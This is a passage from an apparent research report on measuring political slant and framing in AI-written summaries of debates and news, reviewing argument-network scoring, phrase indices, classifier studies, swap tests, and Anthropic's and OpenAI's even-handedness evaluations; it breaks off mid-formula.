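In a debate's network, an argument can support or attack only earlier arguments. Summaries do not always follow speaking order, so Cunningham and colleagues allowed loops in the summaries' networks. If two sentences support each other and nothing attacks them, each repeatedly raises the other's value until both approach 1. Such loops form easily because the classifier is instructed to count agreement as support, so two sentences that agree may each be labeled as supporting the other.

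The published scores fit this explanation well. Once combined support reaches 1, a provision scores 1.00 with no attackers, 0.90 with one and 0.82 with two. Haiku's seven scores were 1.00, 0.90 four times, 0.89 and 0.82. Chains of supporting arguments could have the same effect without loops, and the lists of direct supporters and attackers do not show which happened. Either way, Haiku's scores seem to depend mostly on how many attackers the summary kept. With support at its maximum, cutting the attackers from ten to one raises a provision's score from 0.55 to 0.90, even if the summary cut its supporters just as heavily.

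A summary can also fail the balance measure because of a small change. Sonnet's version of the Better Regulation provision failed because its score moved from 0.47 to 0.54, although both scores describe a nearly even split. Summaries kept the balance of only 19 to 53 percent of provisions, but that does not mean they would mislead a reader about all the others.

The average share of favorable arguments is less sensitive to these problems, though loops can distort it too. Sonnet's averages hardly changed, from 0.53 to 0.52 in one debate and from 0.50 to 0.52 in the other. Haiku's rose from 0.53 to 0.58 and from 0.50 to 0.65. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that Haiku made contested provisions look agreed, especially in the second debate. The evidence for Sonnet is weak because most of its apparent shift may come from the scoring.

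The researchers tried starting values of 0.15 and 0.25 for the arguments and got similar results, but both values are close to 0.2 and produce the same bunching. With a starting value of 0.05, 20 supporters against 10 attackers would score 0.62 and 2 against 1 would score 0.52, so the same proportional summary would make the provision look more contested instead of less.

A better check would be to delete arguments at random from the debate's network until it is as small as the summary's, apply the same rule about loops to both networks, and compare their scores. If the summary still favored the provisions more than random deletion did, the model's choices would be the likely cause. Cunningham and colleagues call their test a proof of concept, which is fair because it covered two debates.

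### Does the loss favor a party or the proposal?

In their separate study of speakers, Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude models covered left-of-center members more fully. The argument study suggests a different tilt, toward the proposal under debate. Butterfield would expect a third, toward the side that won. All three tilts would favor the same side when a left-wing bill passes, but other bills can be used to distinguish them. The table shows which side of the debate would gain from each tilt.

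| The summary favors | Left's bill passes | Left's bill fails | Right's bill passes | Right's bill fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left | Supporters | Supporters | Opponents | Opponents |
| The winning side | Supporters | Opponents | Supporters | Opponents |
| The proposal | Supporters | Supporters | Supporters | Supporters |

Two debates are not enough to fill in this table. The Better Regulation example fits a tilt toward the proposal slightly better than a tilt toward a party, because the proposal's critics came from both the left and the right. Hindsight is a less likely cause, since members debated the provisions before they voted.

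A summary might favor a proposal for ordinary reasons. It usually begins with what the proposal would do, often in its sponsors' words. The member who presents the report tends to speak early, and the Claude models gave early speakers more coverage. Supporters also defend the same text, so their speeches are easy to combine, while opponents may share only their opposition. Triantaphyllides, Bloom and Mölzer, for example, would have disagreed with each other about almost everything, so a single sentence could not represent all three fairly.

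Research outside parliaments gives some support to the idea that summaries tend to lose unusual reasons. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life, and had language models summarize them. It also asked participants whether their opinion differed from most people's. A scoring model rated how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Ratings were up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI for people who thought they were in the minority.

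The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the claim that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. On average, these scored lower than other opinions, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 or 0.002, so the size of the minority does not explain the gap. However, the scoring model's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, and the model might give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. Because the unusual opinions came from both supporters and opponents of tariffs, the result is evidence about rare reasons, and it applies to a losing party only if its members object for many different reasons.

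### Minorities and defeated bills

A tilt toward proposals helps whoever decides what the chamber debates, which is usually the majority. If party A governs for one term and party B for the next, each gains while it is in office and loses in opposition. An auditor who averaged over both terms would find no bias toward either party, even though every summary had understated the opposition's case. A small party that never governs, like party C in the invented chamber, would have its objections shortened under both governments with no offsetting gain.

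To detect this, an auditor should compare supporters with opponents on each bill, as well as comparing parties. The summarizer can reduce the problem by stating the main objection to every contested provision and whether anyone answered it. For the Better Regulation provision, a summary could include the criticism without presenting it as aimed at the programme: "Members who spoke about regulation wanted it simpler; Triantaphyllides opposed the report as a whole, arguing that it favored large companies."

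The problem is easier to see with defeated bills, because a summary that keeps the sponsor's case and drops the objections leaves readers wondering why the chamber rejected an idea that seems popular. Butterfield's whig historian would make the opposite mistake, treating the sponsors as people who stood in the way or forgetting them. An auditor could test for both mistakes by removing the results from summaries of passed and defeated bills and asking readers to guess each vote. If readers expect most of the defeated bills to pass, the summaries probably leave out too much of the opposition's case.

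## Framing: how wording and story line carry political slant

A summary can include every important objection to a bill, attribute each one correctly, and still favor one side through its wording. Framing is the choice of words, order and story line that guides how a reader interprets the same facts.

Suppose the invented chamber votes on the tax on inherited estates, and two models summarize the result.

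> Families won relief from the death tax when the chamber voted 60 to 40 to cut the rate on estates above $5 million from 40 percent to 30. They will keep another $2 billion a year.

> Heirs to estates above $5 million won a tax break when the chamber voted 60 to 40 to cut the rate from 40 percent to 30. The treasury will lose $2 billion a year.

Both summaries give the same vote, threshold, rates and sum of money, so a fact-checker would correct neither. But "relief" suggests the tax was a burden, while "break" suggests the heirs got a favor. The summaries also end differently, the first with what families keep and the second with what the treasury loses.

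A summary would contain an error if it said the rate fell to 20 percent. Leaving out the $5 million threshold would be an omission, and readers might think that every family benefits. To isolate framing, an auditor can list the checkable facts in both summaries and confirm that the lists match. If one summary still leans further than the other, the wording, order or story line is responsible. Many researchers count omission as a kind of framing, since leaving out a threshold also guides interpretation. Separating the two is still useful because it shows whether to add a fact or change the words.

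### Choosing a plot

The American historian Hayden White argued in *Metahistory* (1973) that historians turn a list of events into a story by choosing a plot for it. He named four plots: romance, in which a hero overcomes obstacles; comedy, in which a conflict ends in reconciliation; tragedy, which ends in a fall or defeat; and satire, in which people's efforts achieve little. In White's view, the same events can fit more than one plot, so choosing one is an interpretation even if every fact in the story is right.

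The history of the estate tax bill could be told as a romance, a tragedy, a comedy or a satire. A romance would begin with farmers campaigning against the tax for twenty years and end with their victory. A tragedy would begin when an earlier chamber created the tax to pay for schools. A comedy would end with the parties agreeing on an exemption, and a satire would focus on the members who traded their votes for a new road. When Claude Haiku summarized the Better Regulation debate, it wrote "The consensus seemed to be", which gave a contested debate the ending of a comedy.

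The main objection to White is that if evidence cannot favor one plot over another, historians have no grounds for rejecting a story that makes heroes of the Nazis. The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg raised this objection in *Probing the Limits of Representation* (1992), a volume of essays on Nazism edited by Saul Friedländer. White conceded in the same volume that the facts could rule out some plots, such as a comic telling of the Nazi period. Critics found this hard to reconcile with his earlier theory.

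The objection succeeds against the strong version of White's claim, because plots usually include causal claims that we can test against evidence. If nobody in the chamber changed a clause or a vote to win over an opponent, calling the bill a compromise is false. But we cannot use the record to choose between the farmers' romance and the schools' tragedy, because the choice depends on whether the tax was a good idea. A summarizer has to leave that judgment to the reader, for example by starting with the bill's introduction rather than with either side's grievance.

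### Counting partisan phrases

Vocabulary is the easiest part of framing to measure. In the 2005 Congressional Record, Republicans used "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) used differences like these to build an index of slant for 433 US daily newspapers.

They removed very common words from the Record, counted the two- and three-word phrases that remained, and kept the 1,000 that best distinguished the parties, after dropping phrases that were too rare or too common in newspapers. They then measured how use of each phrase varied with a member's politics. If *y*<sub>*c*</sub> is George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in member *c*'s district or state, and *f*<sub>*pc*</sub> is phrase *p*'s share of all the listed phrases that the member used, they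 fitted the line

*f*<sub>*pc*</sub> = *a*<sub>*p*</sub> + *b*<sub>*p*</sub>*y*<sub>*c*</sub>.

The slope *b*<sub>*p*</sub> is positive for phrases that members from Republican areas prefer. A newspaper *n* then gets the score

*ŷ*<sub>*n*</sub> = Σ *b*<sub>*p*</sub>(*f*<sub>*pn*</sub> − *a*<sub>*p*</sub>) / Σ *b*<sub>*p*</sub>²,

which estimates how Republican a member's constituency would be if that member used the phrases as the newspaper does.

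For example, suppose the list contained only "death tax" and "estate tax", and each member used "death tax" in the same proportion as Bush's share of the vote in their district. "Death tax" would have *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and "estate tax" would have *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. A text that used "death tax" three times and "estate tax" once would score (0.75 + 0.75)/2 = 0.75, the same as a member whose district gave Bush 75 percent of the vote.

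That text could be a fair summary of a debate in which three Republicans said "death tax" and one Democrat said "estate tax", but the index would attribute the speakers' words to the summarizer. This problem is smaller for newspapers. When Gentzkow and Shapiro checked seven phrases, only 10 percent of the uses were in quotations, although for "death tax" it was 36 percent. In a summary of a debate, almost every loaded phrase should come from a speaker.

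Applying the index to summaries of the record it came from therefore mostly measures whom the summary quotes. To measure framing, an auditor should first remove quotations and attributed claims, then score what is left, such as the headline and the linking sentences. The average newspaper used the listed phrases more than 13,000 times in a year, but the unattributed part of a 300-word summary might use one or none, so the auditor would have to pool thousands of summaries by the same model.

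The index is noisy even with plenty of text. Its scores for members of Congress correlated at 0.61 with their actual positions, and from this Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that about 63 percent of the variation in slant between newspapers was noise. The index also counts differences in topic as differences in slant. "Rosa Parks" counts as a Democratic phrase and "Grand Ole Opry" as a Republican one. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, because its frequent use of "African American", a phrase typical of liberal members of Congress, put its score more than 13 standard deviations from the average.

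The scale also has no neutral point, so Gentzkow and Shapiro could compare newspapers with each other but not with unbiased reporting. "Estate tax" is the term in the US tax code, but it counts as Democratic on their index, so a summarizer that always used the legal term would appear to lean left.

### Labeling summaries left, center or right

A classifier labels the politics of a whole text, so it can respond to tone and emphasis that a list of phrases would miss. However, its accuracy depends on the labels it was trained on, and political labels are hard to assign correctly.

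Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine language models label 12,000 US news articles, split equally among left, center and right according to AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched 48 percent of the AllSides labels, compared with the third that guessing would match. The commercial models labeled far too many articles as center. Error rates may also differ between left and right. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content.

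Kennedy and colleagues then had the nine models summarize another 1,000 articles in about 100 tokens each, asking for a faithful version, a centrist one, a left-leaning one and a right-leaning one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged the political leaning of every summary.

| Model | Left-leaning version judged left | Right-leaning version judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 61% |
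| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 (14 billion parameters) | 12% | 7% |

When the judge's label didn't match the requested framing, it was usually center. The researchers conclude that models drift toward centrist framing and suggest that cautious safety training may be the cause. The differences between models are probably real, because the same judge scored them all. But the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was one of the models that overused the center label in the first test, so part of the apparent drift may come from its labeling.

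The faithful summaries are the most relevant to legislative history, but they show the weakest evidence of drift. For the commercial models, the judge's label matched the AllSides label of the original article 41 to 44 percent of the time. No model had matched more than 48 percent of the AllSides labels when it labeled full articles, so summarizing may have changed very little. Kennedy and colleagues could test this by having the judge also label the original articles and comparing each label with that of the summary.

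Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) found almost the opposite in *When Bigger Isn't Better*. They gave 13 open-weight models sets of articles about the same event, with equal numbers from left, center and right publishers, and asked for one summary of each set. A smaller classifier, trained by other developers on news labeled by AllSides, then estimated the political leaning of the summaries. If the summaries had kept the balance of the input, the left, center and right shares would each have been about 33 percent.

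| Model | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 27% | 22% | 51% |

Centrist content made up less than a quarter of every model's output, and right-leaning content had the largest share for 10 of the 13 models. However, the input shares are based on the publishers' ratings, while the output shares come from the classifier. A centrist publisher's article contains many sentences that a classifier might label left or right, so the classifier might find little centrist content in the original articles too. Running the classifier on those articles would show how much of the imbalance the models added.

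Huang and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for fairness. A step-by-step version gave the most consistent improvement, but all three model families mentioned fewer of the people and organizations in the articles when given these prompts. An instruction meant to correct framing can therefore lead a model to omit more.

### Comparing a summary with the model's own partisan versions

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, avoided outside labels. They collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, and had four models summarize each article three times: once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic perspective and once from a pro-Republican one. They then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan set. Their polarization index is

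*P* = (accuracy at telling Democratic from default) − (accuracy at telling Republican from default).

*P* is negative if the default summaries are harder to tell from the Democratic ones, which the researchers call a pro-Democratic bias. *P* averaged −2.8 percentage points, ranging from −9.5 for Google's PaLM 2 on guns to +1.3 for Vicuna, a small model, on the same topic. Vicuna's average over all five topics was almost zero.

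These gaps are small, and the index might instead reflect a model writing a moderate imitation of a Democrat and an exaggerated imitation of a Republican. The Republican summaries would then be easier to spot even if the default ones were neutral. Vijay and colleagues found the articles through Google News and did not report their political slant, so a default summary might sound Democratic because its source did. All four models are also obsolete. The study is reasonable evidence that these models' default wording was closer to their Democratic summaries than to their Republican ones, but weak evidence that they made the summaries more left-leaning than the articles.

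### Measuring the source as well as the summary

A better design compares the slant of a text with the slant of a model's summary of it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses this design on 13,777 articles from 15 US outlets. The summary buttons in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser produced 41,331 summaries, and GPT-5.2 rated both the articles and the summaries on a scale from far left to far right.

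On average, 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones received less slanted summaries, while 95 percent of neutral articles received neutral ones. Some apparent changes must be rating errors, since GPT-5.2's ratings matched those of human raters only 80 percent of the time on this measure. But if errors were equally common in articles and summaries, they should create about as many slanted summaries of neutral articles as neutral summaries of slanted ones. The published percentages imply that, per browser, about 1,650 summaries were less slanted than their articles, while about 440 summaries of neutral articles were slanted. Random error is unlikely to explain most of the reduction, although a classifier might be more likely to rate short texts neutral.

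The toning down was less even when the researchers looked at attitudes to each party.

| Attitude in the article | Articles | Share with a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Democrats | 752 | 35% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33% |
| Favorable to Republicans | 835 | 41% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 23% |

The browsers removed praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them, which left Republicans worse off even though the summaries were milder overall. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may have expressed praise and criticism differently. For example, criticism that reports events is harder to remove than praise that relies on adjectives. This explanation is plausible, but a Republican reader would see the same result either way.

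Edge shows most clearly that accuracy does not ensure even-handed framing. It was the most accurate of the three browsers, with the source article supporting 88 percent of its sentences, but it was also the most lopsided. It toned down 53 percent of right-leaning articles, compared with 34 percent of left-leaning ones.

### Asking experts whether a summary is framed

Human annotators can notice emphasis and insinuation without relying on a list of phrases. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied 15,499 summaries that 27 models had written of BBC articles. In one example, the human-written summary reported that South African burgers and sausages contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat. A model instead wrote of a "growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals", which is more dramatic and much less informative.

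An expert in linguistics labeled 320 summaries as framed or not framed and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. Three OpenAI models voted on all the summaries. The experts found framing in 77.8 percent of the summaries the models voted "framed" and in 16.3 percent of those they voted "not framed". The researchers therefore counted each summary as 0.778 or 0.163, depending on the vote, instead of 1 or 0, and averaged these values to get a model's framing rate.

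By this measure, human-written summaries of political news had a framing rate of about 53 percent, and nearly all the larger models had a higher one. The correction uses the same pair of error rates for every model, though the voters may misjudge some models' style more than others'. No model can score below 16 percent or above 78 percent, so the published rates make the models look more alike than the votes did.

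The test does not show which side a framed summary favors. It also counts selective omission as framing, and a one-sentence summary has to omit nearly everything. For a partisan debate, an auditor would need to check the annotators too, because a Democrat and a Republican might disagree about whether "tax relief" is loaded. The auditor could recruit annotators from both parties and report how often they agree.

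### Comparing a speaker's position before and after

Political scientists often estimate a politician's position from the words of a speech, placing each speaker on a scale such as left to right. In *Machine Minds and Political Divides*, Greene, Cross and Greene apply this method to summaries of European Parliament speeches. They compare the position estimated from each original speech with the one estimated from its summary. They also look for gender stereotypes, which they expect models to amplify.

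This method suits debates well because it uses each speaker's own words as the baseline. It can also separate a drift to one side from a drift to the center. If *x* is the position of a speech and *x*′ the position of its summary, an auditor could fit

*x*′ = *α* + *βx*,

with zero at the center. A negative *α* would mean that the summaries move everyone to the left. A *β* below 1 would mean that they pull speakers closer together. Suppose three members stand at −1, 0 and +1. Summaries at −1.3, −0.3 and 0.7 would have moved them all left (*α* = −0.3), while summaries at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would have halved the distance between them (*β* = 0.5). The second set has no average slant but makes opponents sound as if they nearly agree.

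The method's weakness is that it compares texts of different lengths and styles. If a model replaces every speaker's vocabulary with its own, the estimated positions will bunch together even when the summaries report each argument correctly. An auditor could check for this by having people write plain summaries of some speeches and seeing whether the positions estimated from those summaries bunch together too.

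### Asking readers from both parties

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the slant of two answers at a time. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased toward Democratic views. Readers perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Simply instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, readers thought nearly every model's answer leaned left.

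The most persuasive part of this result is that readers from both parties saw a lean to the left. If only Republicans had seen it, they might have been reacting to any answer that differed from their own views. But the models were answering questions, not summarizing documents, and readers could judge the answers without consulting a source.

Readers who have not seen a debate cannot tell whether a summary's slant comes from the summarizer or the speakers. If most members spoke against a tax, an accurate summary will sound hostile to it. A better test would show readers from each party the speeches and two summaries, and ask which summary comes closer to passing Anthropic's Ideological Turing Test for their own side.

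### Why the results point in different directions

The news studies seem to disagree about almost everything.

| Study | What it summarized | What it compared | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijay and colleagues | Single articles of unknown leaning | Default summary with the model's own partisan versions | Closer to Democrats |
| Pastorino and Moosavi | Single BBC articles | Model's summary with a human-written one | Larger models frame more |
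| Huang and colleagues | Balanced sets of articles | Classifier's labels with equal thirds | Too little center, usually too much right |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Single articles, balanced overall | Judge's label with the prompt or the AllSides label | Drift to the center |
| Xia and colleagues | Single articles from 15 outlets | Article with its summary, using the same classifier | Milder, especially about praise of Republicans |

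Huang and colleagues found almost no centrist output, while Kennedy and colleagues found far too much, although both relied on AllSides ratings. The choice of measure probably explains much of this disagreement, since one classifier seems to use the center label rarely and the other too often. Each team could check this by running the other's classifier on its own summaries.

A model's age may also matter. Vijay and colleagues tested models from 2023, and many of the 27 models in *Frame In, Frame Out* are older still, while Xia and colleagues collected summaries in early 2026. Developers have worked on political neutrality in the meantime, but no study gave old and new models the same articles and scored them the same way, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Models also don't all lean in the same direction. Huang and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma model leaned slightly left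 and the largest leaned strongly right.

Differences in input explain some of the remaining variation in results. A model summarizing several articles has to choose among competing accounts, while a browser summarizing one opinionated article can produce a more neutral version just by dropping adjectives. The results also depend on what the summary is compared with. A summary can be milder than a partisan article and still more dramatic than a BBC journalist's sentence, so Xia and colleagues do not contradict Pastorino and Moosavi.

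The finding that current browser summaries usually tone down partisan news is the most credible of these, because its study was the only one to measure the source and the summary in the same way. None of the five studies gives good evidence that models as a group push news to the left or to the right.

### Speakers' words and the summarizer's words

Milder wording may improve a news summary, but it can be a mistake in a summary of a debate. If a member of party B calls the estate tax cut "theft from schoolchildren", a summary that says "party B expressed concern about education funding" misreports the speech. Xia and colleagues found that browser summaries toned down anger in 56 percent of the articles that expressed it. A model that did the same to a debate would make the angrier party, which is often the opposition, seem to care little about losing.

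An even-handed summary of a debate should therefore keep speakers' language as strong as it was in the chamber, make clear who used it, and keep its own wording as plain as possible. A fair sentence about the tax might read: "The chamber cut the tax on estates above $5 million, which supporters called a 'death tax' and opponents called a fair charge on inherited wealth."

Quotation marks can also introduce slant. Putting them around "death tax" but not around "fair charge" makes one side's phrase look suspect and the other's look like ordinary English. The sentence above has this flaw, and quoting both phrases or neither would fix it.

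To audit a large set of summaries, a researcher could separate the words attributed to speakers from the summarizer's own. The researcher could then use position scaling to check whether the attributed words preserve the differences between speakers, and a phrase index to look for party vocabulary in the rest. The researcher should also compare the verbs that introduce each party's arguments, since "explained" is more favorable to a speaker than "insisted".

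Order and story line are harder to audit than word choice. If an editor replaced every loaded word in the two estate tax summaries with a neutral one, the first would still end with the families' gain and the second with the treasury's loss, and counting phrases would not detect the difference. An auditor could ask readers from both parties, after they read a summary, what problem the bill was meant to solve and who lost by it. If they mostly name the problem one side emphasizes and overlook the people the other side says lost, the story line is probably slanted.

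## Equal treatment when the parties are exchanged

An auditor can also look for slant with a swap test, which involves exchanging the parties in the input and checking whether the output changes only as it should. This doesn't require choosing a baseline or recruiting readers from both parties. Suppose a speech usually gets three sentences in the summary when the transcript lists the speaker as a Democrat, but only one when it lists the same speaker as a Republican. Nothing else in the transcript changed, so the party label caused the difference.

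### Why the test needs no agreed center

Let *D* be a transcript, *f* the summarizer and *σ* the operation of exchanging two parties' names. The summarizer passes if

*f*(*σ*(*D*)) = *σ*(*f*(*D*)).

Summarizing a transcript with the parties exchanged should give the same result as summarizing the original and then exchanging the names in the summary. A model's wording varies from run to run, so an auditor compares averages over many summaries.

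People who disagree about whether the opposition in the invented chamber deserves 90 words or 200 can still agree that the number should not depend on which party is in opposition. None of the baselines for that debate names a party, so a summarizer that followed any of them consistently would pass a test that exchanges the parties.

The test works less well with real debates, because the parties differ in what they have said and done. If an auditor exchanged the parties in the 2005 debate over the Guantanamo cases, the record would show two Democrats trying to end the cases and a Republican defending them. A model that had learned about the debate in training might notice the error and change its summary for that reason, rather than because it favored a party.

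Some evaluations have a model argue for one party's position and then for the other's, instead of exchanging the party labels. The two answers should differ because the positions do, so someone has to judge whether they are equally good. This can also reward false balance. If one user requests an argument that the bill costs households $400 a year and another requests an argument for the official figure of $40, the two answers should not be equally convincing. Exchanging labels avoids this problem because the model should correct the $400 claim whichever party makes it.

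### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic released an evaluation based on mirrored requests in November 2025. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The model answers each prompt in a separate conversation. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then assesses the answers in three ways:

- Even-handedness: whether both answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
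- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments.
- Refusals: whether the model declines the request.

The grader produces a probability for each judgment. Anthropic converts these into yes or no with a threshold of 0.5 and reports the percentages.

| Published | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
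| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

The November comparison was slightly unfair to GPT-5 and Gemini. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions for its chatbot, which tell Claude to be even-handed, while the other two ran without any such instructions. GPT-5's 89 percent may therefore understate how even-handed ChatGPT was at the time.

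The April scores come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. The 99 percent figure is from Anthropic's October post on the US midterms, as reported in The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, could not find that run's number of pairs, grader or margin of error. If Anthropic used the same 1,350 pairs, 99 percent would mean about 14 failures, compared with about 68 at 95 percent. Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to tell new models apart.

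The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 mirrored pairs of its own, with a judge from another developer. The judge rated Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That result is consistent with Anthropic's figure but does little to confirm it, because a model that is even-handed only 92 percent of the time would pass all 36 pairs about one time in 20.

The tasks Anthropic describes include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, opinions and evaluations of evidence, but not summaries of a supplied text. Two persuasive essays for opposing sides are an even-handed pair if they are equally one-sided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35 percent of its answers. That may be reasonable when the user asks for one side's case, but a summary of a contested debate should nearly always include both sides.

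The evaluation also differs from how people usually discuss politics with Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week and finds that about 5.75 percent of US conversations in the company's consumer app touch on politics, policy or social issues. People follow the news, research policy and learn about candidates, and much of that is closer to summarizing than to writing persuasive essays.

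### Can a developer's model grade its own answers?

Anthropic's scores come from a Claude model grading other Claude models, so the grader might score their style too favorably or miss a slant that it shares. Anthropic reports that other graders gave similar results. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. Anthropic also published the prompts and the grader's instructions, so others can repeat the test.

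The reply is fairly convincing on favoritism, especially since the Claude grader put Gemini and Grok slightly ahead of both Claude models. It is less convincing on shared blind spots, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may agree only because they make the same mistakes. The 92 percent agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the six models averaged about 90 percent, and two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree 82 percent of the time.

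Anthropic describes where the graders differed in an appendix that covers a subsample of 250 prompts. Their even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer only observed that the issue was complex or one side's case was noticeably better argued. Claude's stricter reading is better for summaries, because a vague sentence about party B's objections can be polite but uninformative.

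A larger comparison found more disagreement between graders. For *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had three models from different developers grade the same answers to mirrored requests. The graders rated between 85.9 and 97.2 percent of the pairs even-handed, a wider range than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in Anthropic's table. But they agreed on which topics caused the most trouble, so such tests are better at finding a model's weak spots than at giving it an overall score.

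### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI published a different kind of test a month before Anthropic published its own. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, for example, one user complains of "racist border militarization" and another says that the country is being invaded.

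GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 (unbiased) to 1. It looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other without being asked to, and refusing without a good reason.

OpenAI scores each answer separately against its own standard of objectivity, so its results depend on that standard in a way that a swap test's results do not. But separate scoring can catch a model that adopts each user's slant. A swap test could miss this problem because the model's answers to a liberal and a conservative may be equally enthusiastic.

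Among the older models, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models show about 30 percent less bias than earlier models. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, especially the liberal ones. But the charged liberal and conservative questions are not exact counterparts, so the liberal ones may have been more provocative.

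*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (Edwards, 2025) argues that OpenAI's paper reveals something different from the objectivity the company talks about. Much of the test covers how ChatGPT responds to the user's opinions, which matters little for summarizing a debate because the user may not express any. Uneven coverage matters much more, and OpenAI lists it among the three most common forms of bias it found. However, the test excludes web search, so it provides no evidence about how a model chooses its sources.

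### Exchanging politicians' names in news articles

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, ran a swap test on four automatic summarizers, all now obsolete. They took 157,648 news articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. In each article, they replaced the politician's name with the other's and, in other versions, with Barack Obama's and George W. Bush's. They used each summarizer to summarize the original and altered versions.

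The three models that wrote their own sentences, rather than copying them, named Trump less often than the other presidents in summaries of the same article. They also used the word "administration" less often when the article was about Trump, which made government decisions sound more like one person's acts. Most of the models used the title "Vice President" more often for Biden than for the other presidents, even in articles from 2021, when he was president.

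The "Vice President" result probably reflects old training data rather than political preference. Developers had trained these models to summarize on news from 2007 to 2015. Biden was vice president for most of that period, and Trump had not yet held office. The same data might explain some of the other differences. Zhou and Tan explicitly decline to call the summaries anti-Trump. With so many articles, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the tests do not show how much of a difference a reader would notice.

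Zhou and Tan do not specify which differences ideal summaries should have. An article that replaces Trump's name with Biden's in an account of Trump's impeachment trial is false, so a model could reasonably summarize it more cautiously. An auditor can reduce this problem by exchanging names only in articles about events that could have involved either politician, such as signing a bill or meeting a foreign leader.

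### Party names on parliamentary motions

A motion is a proposal that legislators vote on, and an auditor can attach any party's name to it without changing its text. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, did this with 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the persuasive introductions and kept only the parts that proposed action. They then had models vote for or against each motion, first with no party named and then with each party's name in turn.

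Let *R*(*x*, *i*) be 1 if the model supports motion *i* when it comes from party *x*, and 0 if it does not. Let *R*(–, *i*) be its vote with no party named. Over *n* motions, the Entity Bias Index is

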